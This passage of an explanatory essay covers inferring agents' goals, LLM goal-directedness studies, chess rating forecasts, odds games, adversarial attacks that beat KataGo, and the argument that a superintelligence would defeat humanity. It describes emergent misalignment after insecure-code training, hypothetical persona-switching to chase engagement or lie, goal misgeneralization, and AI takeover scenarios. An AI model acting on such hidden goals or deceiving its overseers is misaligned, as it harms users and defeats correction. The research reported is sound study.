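The answer depends heavily on what you measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed if its goal can be "to perform exactly these actions". MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. And if the mouse wanted water but you recorded only the cheese, you might conclude that it had no goal.

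### Many goals fit the same behavior

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues chose to ignore the direction because they wanted to know how unlikely it was that the mouse's results were an accident. But it points to a larger problem, which is that you can't infer an agent's goal without assuming something about how well the agent pursues it, and you can't judge that without knowing the goal. For example, if you believed that the driver in the earlier example takes the wrong turn 90 percent of the time, the same two left turns would make the beach 99 percent likely.

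Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argued that no amount of observation is enough to determine an agent's goal. Even if you knew what an agent would do in every possible situation, its behavior would fit three descriptions equally well: it pursues some goal perfectly, it has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it, or it has no goal and follows a long list of habits. Choosing the simplest description doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these are about as simple as any, and can be simpler than a sensible account of a human being, which has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in getting it.

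This is less of a problem for forecasting than it appears, because all these descriptions predict the same actions. It matters more if you want to help the agent get what it wants, or if you expect it to become more capable. Suppose a driver keeps ending up at the airport. If you give them a better map, they will still go to the airport if that was their goal, but they will start arriving at the beach if they had been trying to get there and taking wrong turns.

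A more ordinary difficulty is that forecasters have usually seen the agent in only some situations. MacDermott and colleagues found a small example in a simulated world where an agent walks along a cliff to reach a goal area. When they made the area larger, the agent got its reward at the nearest part of it and had no reason to go further. Under the measure, the agent then appeared to be aiming for those few nearest squares, because that narrower goal is harder to achieve by accident. An observer who accepted the narrower goal would have predicted this agent's path just as well.

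*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer case in which people could correctly forecast an agent's competence but be wrong about its goal. The agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform video game, by earning a reward whenever it reached a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skillfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

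Someone who had watched the training could have correctly predicted that the agent would get through levels it had never seen. They would probably also have predicted, wrongly, that it would collect the coin. They couldn't have learned otherwise from the training, because collecting the coin and reaching the end required the same actions. The remedy is to vary the situation. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

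Final goals and instrumental subgoals are especially hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect a later result only through an intermediate step, its behavior will look at least as strongly directed at the step as at the result. For example, an agent working toward something next week must also look as if it cares about the state of the world tomorrow. So if you see an agent gathering money, you can't tell from this alone whether it wants money for its own sake. You may be able to predict that it will keep gathering money for now, but not what it will do once it has enough.

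### Do language models use their abilities toward a goal?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem easier to read, because users tell them what to do. But a model may not put its full ability into the goal a user gives it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

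Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and a model using its full ability would reach 17 cm. If the model reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A weak model can score 1 by using its full ability.

To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. In one part, the model had to estimate the height of a block and could take any number of measurements, each off by about 10 percent. All eight models took fewer measurements when this was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and continued without taking more. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

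Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. But forecasters may still predict too much success if they measure a system's abilities one at a time and assume it will use all of them. The low scores also don't prove that the models lacked goals, because the study measured only how well they pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model following those goals would take fewer measurements.

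In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate small mazes and looked for signs that it was drawn toward something other than the stated goal. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to how well the model did, so its success didn't depend on a maze's particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the exit in every run.

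Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, with a useless key on one of two equally short routes, it picked up the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the exit in 71 percent of those runs, compared with 76 percent when there was no key. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested that the key was important. The runs with a door could not have revealed this pull toward the key, because picking it up there looked like a purely instrumental subgoal.

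In principle, an observer who can design enough different environments can work out an agent's goal from its behavior. Arghal and colleagues note that the proof assumes a perfectly rational agent that can see everything relevant, which they think is unlikely to be true of language models. So they also trained small programs called probes to read a model's internal activity as it moved through a maze. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the exit, and the model's moves mostly made sense given that map. Such a map can help distinguish a model that has a different goal from one that has the right goal but is mistaken about where it is.

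### One agent or many characters?

With a language model, you also have to decide which agent you are trying to predict. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge number of documents. To do this well, the model has to represent what the people in those documents believe and want. The developer then trains it further to answer users helpfully. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this second stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already play, called the Assistant. If that is right, the model is more like an author than a character, and you can often predict a chatbot by asking what a character like the Assistant would do.

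This idea explains some odd results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, the models also began to say in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in your code is probably malicious, unlike someone who is only following your instructions. Marks and colleagues are mostly explaining results that were already known, which is easier than predicting them. Still, it is hard to see why the wording of the request would matter so much if the models had learned only a habit of writing bad code.

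Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the model's behavior the Assistant character explains. One view is that the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. The opposite view is that it has no goals and only simulates characters who do. One of their experiments is some evidence against the strictest version of the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads would mean a harmless question about dice, and tails would mean a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so the Assistant was not speaking. It continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations, it systematically favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred as the Assistant, while the version without the second stage of training was typically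 close to even.

The whole model may have acquired the Assistant character's preferences, or the character's traits may have leaked into text that belongs to someone else. Dumas, writing on the forum LessWrong, prefers the explanation that the character has some power over the system that simulates it. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question.

A model might also act on a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the model learns to switch to another character whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would pursue engagement, even if each character wanted only to be helpful. Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty, in which a developer wants a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a well-informed character who lies, or switch to a character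 whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. The answer about the Olympics would be the same, but only the first method is a reason to expect lies about other things.

Developers greatly increased the second stage of training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona model predicted chatbots' behavior as well as before. They think this could change as that stage grows, particularly if developers train models for work unlike anything a human character does, such as directly running the machinery in hundreds of factories.

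## How well do ratings predict that the stronger player will win?

A chess forecaster can skip most of these questions about goals, because both players want to win and the rules define winning. The forecaster still has to estimate how strong each player is. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a numerical method for this in the United States in the 1950s, and the world chess federation, FIDE, adopted it from 1971, according to Regan's *Chess and Informatics* (2017).

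The method gives each player one number. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A gap of 100 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.64, a gap of 400 gives 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The calculation uses no information about moves, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could make the forecast.

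After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets how fast ratings move. Suppose K is 20, a common value. A player who is 100 points stronger than the opponent gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat. A draw costs about 3 points, because the forecast was for more than half a point. Someone whose rating is too high will keep scoring less than expected and drift down until the forecasts match the results. A rating is therefore a compressed track record.

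### A score is not a chance of winning

An expected score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64 percent chance of winning. Over 100 games, it could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or it could mean 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Both add up to 64 points. What they have in common is that wins exceed losses by 28, and that margin is all the formula predicts. If w and l are the chances of winning and losing, and s is the expected score, then

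w − l = 2s − 1.

To convert an expected score into a chance of winning, you need to know how often the players draw, which depends on the game, how strong both players are and the starting position. The draw rate matters less when the rating gap is large. A player rated 400 points higher should win between 82 and 91 percent of games, and one rated 800 points higher should win 98 or 99 percent.

The best chess programs are so close in strength that the stronger one often fails to win a given game. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game match between the two leading engines. In 2025, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish scored 57.5 percent of the points, which corresponds to a gap of about 53 rating points. A prediction that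 Stockfish would win each game would have been wrong 64 times.

Betting on the whole match is much safer because a small advantage adds up over many games. A player with those same chances in every game would win about 97 percent of 100-game matches if the games were independent. Stockfish won its twelfth season title in a row by beating an engine called Reckless in the next season's final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

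### When neither side can force a win

Some games end in a draw if both sides play perfectly. In such a game you can win only if your opponent makes a mistake, so a player who is good enough to avoid every losing move can't be beaten, however strong the opponent is.

Checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a losing mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced a proof of this in 2007, after running dozens of computers almost continuously since 1989. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until they could connect it to those positions. They didn't have to examine all of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions, because showing that one side can hold a draw takes only one good answer to each of the other side's moves. Their program, Chinook, can no longer lose from the normal starting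 position, but it also can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. In 1994, Chinook drew six games in a row against Marion Tinsley, who had lost fewer than ten games since 1950. Tinsley then fell ill and withdrew.

The ceiling is different in other games, such as Hex, where two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A draw is impossible, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the first player must have it. The mathematician John Nash found this argument in the 1940s. It shows that a perfect player who moves first will win, but it doesn't identify any good moves.

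Chess has been solved only for positions with up to seven pieces. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that experts already agreed the game should be a draw. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), three quarters of the games in his 1886 title match still had a winner, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

Correspondence chess gives better evidence. Players may use engines and can spend days or weeks on a move. In the first world championship final, which ended in 1953, 22 of 85 games were draws, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. In the 30th, which ended in 2019, 127 of 136 were. The 32nd had slightly fewer draws, but only because one player forfeited nearly all his games and another seems to have entered a move wrongly. The Spectator found one ordinary win in the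 other 120 games.

The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). Ten players shared the title. By August 2026, the players in the 34th final had finished 54 percent of their games, and every finished game was a draw, as Tani noted with regret in the 2026 report.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd title, described what trying to win is now like in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Against Sergey Osipov, he had a four-step plan to make Black push a pawn to a square where it would do harm. Getting the pawn partway took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the next step, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and they drew on move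 119. When Edwards checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he was proud of.

These results don't prove that chess is a draw, because both players in a correspondence game use similar engines, which may make the same mistakes, and a far stronger player might beat them all. But the share of draws has risen over the past twenty years as engines have become much stronger. If such analysis could find a forced win for White, the better-prepared players would probably have started finding it.

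Organizers who want decisive games now have to start them from unbalanced positions. TCEC uses openings that favor one side, and each engine plays each opening from both sides. The African Chess Confederation explained in its coverage of an earlier season that engines had improved so much that organizers needed heavily biased openings to separate them. Sometimes the bias is too great, and each engine wins with the favored side. When Stockfish and Leela met in the final of early 2019, 81 of the 100 games were draws, so the 43 draws in 2025 probably reflect the openings as much as the engines.

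Correspondence players are trying similar remedies. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) wrote that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments are drawn, and announced a trial of a scoring system that gives more credit for a draw with extra material. A participant in another event, which imposed the openings, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that they were pleased to be playing where nearly all the games would not be draws.

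### How high could a chess rating go?

If a weaker player can sometimes draw against anyone, that limits how far any rating can exceed that player's. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, imagined a player rated 2800, about the level of the world's best humans, who draws one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. This player's expected score is 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points, so perfect play would be rated just under 3600.

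Regan also reached this figure by judging players from their moves instead of their results. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games might contain 1,500 important decisions. Using a strong engine's values for the moves, as in the model described earlier, Regan fits two numbers to the player's choices: how sensitive the player is to small differences in value, and how consistently the player avoids bad moves. From these he projects the average error the player would make on a fixed set of positions, and converts it to a rating:

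rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

An average error of 0.0572, for example, gives a rating of about 2690. An error of zero gives 3571.

Within the human range, the method works well on large samples. For the strongest tournaments up to January 2012, the players' average official rating was 2760, and the rating Regan calculated from nearly 52,000 moves was 2742. Estimates for single tournaments were much noisier, and one was 154 points too low. Because the method doesn't need game results, Regan could apply it to people who played before ratings existed, such as the American champion Paul Morphy, whose most important games of the 1850s and 1860s were rated at 2344. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, also used it to check whether the rating scale had drifted, and found little or no inflation over time.

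The method fails at the top of the rating scale. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan extended several newer fits to the point of zero error. One gave perfect play a rating of 3193, which is lower than the ratings of existing engines, and another gave about 3500. Extending a different measure, how often a player picks the engine's first choice, gave more than 5000, though strong engines themselves agree on the best move only about 75 percent of the time. Regan explains that the analysis behind all these figures has a playing strength of about 3100 to 3200, so he can't trust any estimate above that. The method needs an engine stronger than the players it judges, and no such engine exists for the strongest player, whose strength can be estimated only from game results.

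For that reason, Regan prefers an argument about results. He calls a player "top-class" if it would score at least 25 percent against every possible opponent, and thinks it plausible that the best engines qualify when they have plenty of time and vary their play a little. The variation matters because an opponent who knew exactly how an engine would reply could steer it toward its mistakes. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points above it. Regan concludes that perfect play probably has a rating between 3500 and 4000. This estimate rests on a guess about opponents nobody has met, but the guess is modest, given how rarely anybody now beats a well-prepared engine from a fair start.

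### Where ratings stop being a guide

Forecasts depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of them. Two groups who never play each other can therefore have scales that start in different places, and Regan estimates that Chess.com ratings are at least 200 points higher than FIDE's for the same strength. Engines mostly play other engines, and grandmasters rarely face them on even terms, so subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's doesn't give a reliable forecast. The same problem weakens the estimates of perfect play, which take one starting point from human ratings and another from engine ratings.

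A single number per player also can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. People now use similar ratings to rank chatbots, based on which of two answers users prefer. Circles can arise there even if every user is consistent. Suppose one user ranks three chatbots A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each chatbot wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same rating, and the forecast for every pair is 50 percent when the true win rate is 67 or 33 percent. In chess, differences in style seem to cause only small distortions like this. But in Go, a strong program has lost to a much weaker one that had learned to exploit its blind spot.

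Hardly anyone has checked the formula for very large rating gaps. The randomized player in the forty-turn game survived one game in 7,500. If surviving counted as a draw, the formula would put that player about 1,670 points below Deep Blue, but confirming that would take tens of thousands of games. Forecasters usually get such figures by adding up smaller gaps. If A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, they put A 800 above C. For many years, FIDE counted any gap of more than 400 points as 400 when it updated ratings.

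Accidents are likely to make the formula's predictions wrong before lack of skill does. Leela lost one of its games in 2025 by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. One of Edwards's two wins came from a clerical error. If a program loses one game in a thousand to crashes, it can't score above 99.9 percent, whatever its rating.

### The safer forecast

A player's expected score is its chance of winning plus half its chance of drawing, so its chance of winning can't be higher than its expected score, and its chance of not losing can't be lower. If 60 percent of games are draws, the player with the 100-point advantage wins 34 percent of the time and avoids defeat 94 percent of the time. Predicting that this player will not lose is therefore much more reliable than predicting that it will win.

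The two forecasts move further apart as both players get closer to the ceiling. CCLA also counts upsets in the correspondence finals, apparently meaning wins over a player who finished higher. There were 108 upsets in the 939 games of the first nine finals, and 7 in the 1,208 games of the 24th to the 32nd. By the later finals, the better players rarely beat weaker ones, but they lost to them even less often than before.

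Even the safer forecast assumes that neither player starts at a disadvantage. Stockfish was the best engine in the world in 2025 and still lost 21 games out of 100 when the organizers chose the openings. A perfect player can't save a lost position against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and the size of the disadvantage it can overcome depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes.

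## Can a stronger player still lose to a handicap or a blind spot?

Badly mismatched chess players can still have an even game if the stronger one gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. Odds games also measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In 2023 the blogger titotal described playing Stockfish at odds in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* titotal put their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3550. From an even start, the rating formula gives a player that far behind one chance in 1.3 million.

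titotal played ten games at queen odds and lost only one. The strategy was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, where a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. If both sides exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

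Stockfish was much harder to beat with smaller handicaps. When it was missing two bishops, titotal won about half the games. At rook odds, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, partly because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. At knight odds, titotal never came close to winning.

titotal aimed these results at an argument by Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and saw no point in working out the details of a fight the amateur was bound to lose. "I can beat Stockfish. All I need is an extra queen," titotal answered, and concluded that some deficits are too large for any amount of intelligence to make up.

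Some readers accepted that there must be a limit but doubted that titotal had found it. Stockfish's developers had not prepared it to start a queen down, and it looks for moves that hold up against the best replies, not moves that confuse a weak player. One reader suggested using the enormous databases of online games to build an engine with a superhuman ability to trap people in handicap games. This suggestion amounted to a forecast, which other people tested within two years.

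### Playing against a person who makes mistakes

An ordinary engine evaluates a move by what happens after the best reply it can find. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against the best replies, so it tends to pick the move that loses by the smallest margin, even if a human could easily win the resulting position.

Suppose an engine is a rook down and has two moves to choose from. The first exchanges queens and leaves it five points behind, and its opponent will then make a mistake in only 5 percent of games. The second keeps the queens on the board and leaves it seven points behind if the opponent finds a hard-to-see reply, which a human misses 30 percent of the time. An engine that assumes perfect replies plays the first move, even though the second gives it six times the chance of saving the game.

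The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero began with a setting called "contempt", which makes the engine expect weaker play from its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the first queen-odds version, using this setting alone, performed at only about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that after about a year, volunteers started training networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explained that the training opponents were Maia networks, which imitate human moves.

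Training of this kind gives an engine practice both at being behind and at playing against humanlike mistakes, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Unfamiliar positions were part of the problem. With contempt alone, Leela played reasonably when missing a rook and a knight but poorly when missing only one bishop, which leaves an unusual imbalance between the light and dark squares.

Before Leela's networks for odds play, the best result by an engine giving knight odds in official matches against grandmasters was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, according to Marcogio9 (2024), who posts for the Leela team. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, later lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds by 14 to 2. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, and that the larger handicap helped him less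 than expected.

By late 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. titotal had calculated that an extra queen made titotal as strong as a player rated 3900, but that figure depended on the opponent being Stockfish and on who received the queen. In a passage titotal quotes, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who later helped to run the Leela bots, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably blunder a piece anyway.

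titotal's broader claim survived. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, and after several attempts beat Leela when it started without both bishops and both knights. Leela had so few pieces left that the reader could check each of its possible moves for threats.

### Skill is not enough without time

On November 29, 2025, 19 players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

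Leela scored 71 percent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives it a performance rating of 2321. With so few games, the true figure could easily be 100 points higher or lower. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Still, these games are better evidence than the million or so that the bots have played online, because the organizers offered prizes for wins and draws and could rule out cheating. Online, people who start winning easily tend to move on to something harder, and many play worse because they copy Leela's fast pace.

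The people who won in Jerusalem had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent on Lichess, which compares each player's moves with Stockfish's, and some lost with 90 to 92. The winners simplified into endgames where the extra material decided the result, much as titotal had. The losers mostly avoided obvious blunders, but Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something or ran short of time.

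Leela's results at rook odds depended heavily on the time control. In blitz games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, it played 59 games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in classical games at the same handicap was almost 600 points lower. A player rated 2600 should therefore expect to beat Leela at rook odds in a slow game and lose to it in a fast one. Forecasting the result requires knowing how long the human has to think, as well as both players' strength and the size of the handicap.

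Leela also lost some half points because it plays as if its opponents are strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so if the opening goes badly it will often allow a draw by repetition. Weaker players took these draws and stronger ones played on, which is one reason Leela's performance rating was higher, at 2417, against the better half of the field.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 blitz games when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela took over 86 percent of the points in the first 300 games or so. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, which mattered because a win took more than 70 moves on average. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, outscored Leela, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Xiong had a losing score on the first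 day and said that many earlier fast games against the queen-odds bot had helped. A forecast based on players' first games against Leela would have underrated those who could practice against it.

### Two stones against KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and won two games to one.

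Shin Jin-seo won a Go series against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin still lost the first game heavily. In the second, he used a long standard sequence early on to settle much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. KataGo had therefore recovered about 12 of the 17 points in that game. Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

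Nothing in the match suggests that Shin would win without a handicap. The best human players lost matches to AI on even terms in 2016 and 2017, by 4 to 1 and 3 to 0. It is also unclear whether two stones would be enough for Shin to beat a program trained to exploit human mistakes, as Leela's odds networks are.

### KataGo's blind spot

A player much weaker than Shin had already beaten KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap. A human professional given nine extra stones would beat almost any human or machine.

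The method came from an experiment in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it consult that copy to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new adversary.

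The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than any human. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 36 games out of 50.

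The adversary is otherwise a bad player and loses to amateurs. Those amateurs would lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary, and ratings can't represent such a cycle. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, and also won on a public server after giving it a nine-stone handicap. People have since used the same trick against several other leading programs.

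KataGo's record showed no sign of this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. Nearly all of KataGo's opponents had been trying to play good Go, and good players have little reason to steer a game toward such rings. The record therefore supported a forecast about opponents like these, but it was much weaker evidence about an opponent who had studied KataGo to find its mistakes.

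Self-play can leave such gaps in far simpler games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested similar programs on Connect Four and Chomp, small games in which a computer can look up the perfect move. The programs played strongly overall but repeatedly failed to follow the exact sequences of moves that perfect play required. Training them on the perfect answers made these failures much less common, but no such answers are available for full-sized Go.

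### How far did the defenses help?

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. For the first of the two, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defense.

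| Program attacked | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
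| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move, so every attack in the table beat a superhuman setting at least occasionally. In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

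The defenses made attacks require more computing power, and some attacks failed once the program searched further ahead. Defending against any one known attack took little effort. But the programs did not learn the general lesson that a ring can be captured, which a human can teach a novice, and attacks using slightly different rings still worked.

By September 2026, KataGo's developers had moved its training to transformer models. That change alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer program had it too. Showing that the old attacks fail against the new models would not be enough either, because each defended program in these experiments beat the original adversary nearly every time and then lost to a newly trained one.

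## Does the argument carry over from games to the open world?

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, would kill everyone, though they do not claim to know how. The book's online supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares this to a chess game against Stockfish 17, where you could predict that Stockfish would win without being able to predict its moves. They think the same holds for an AI acting in the world. As the AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to foresee, but it becomes easier to foresee that it will achieve the outcome it is steering toward.

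The comparison with chess supports only half of the book's conclusion, the success forecast "It will get what it wants". That forecast would be equally true of an AI that wanted people to flourish. The rules of chess make the players opponents, but whether an AI and humanity are opponents depends on what the AI wants. To get from "it will succeed" to "we will die", Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that most goals an AI might have would lead it to take what people need to live. Some critics call this subgoal forecast untestable, and a chess engine's record is no evidence for or against it.

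### What chess supplies

Even the success forecast relies on conditions that the rules of chess provide. Everyone knows the goal, and the starting position gives a good player at least a draw. Both sides start with the same pieces and see the whole board, chance plays no part, and each move takes effect immediately.

In the open world, an agent's goal may be impossible. No amount of intelligence will produce a perpetual motion machine. For most ambitious goals, such as persuading a hostile government to disarm, nobody knows how much better an agent could do than the best people.

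Luck matters less in a long contest. If the more capable side wins each round 55 percent of the time, it wins a best-of-101 contest 84 percent of the time and a best-of-1,001 contest more than 99.9 percent of the time. Its chance of winning a conflict therefore depends heavily on whether one event settles it or thousands of small ones do. These figures hold only if the rounds are independent. If the stronger side doesn't know about an off switch, it can lose every round at once.

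The post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly complains that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, was superhuman only when both sides started equal. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and experts could understand most of its moves. As the odds games showed, how much a handicap matters depends on the opponent and the clock, so we can't tell who would win just from the fact that people start with all the power stations. An AI that can earn money or copy itself could also catch up.

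Some of the differences favor the AI. A chess engine can't bribe its opponent or make an illegal move, but an agent in the world has options that nobody has listed, and a defender has to worry about all of them.

### Who sets the pace?

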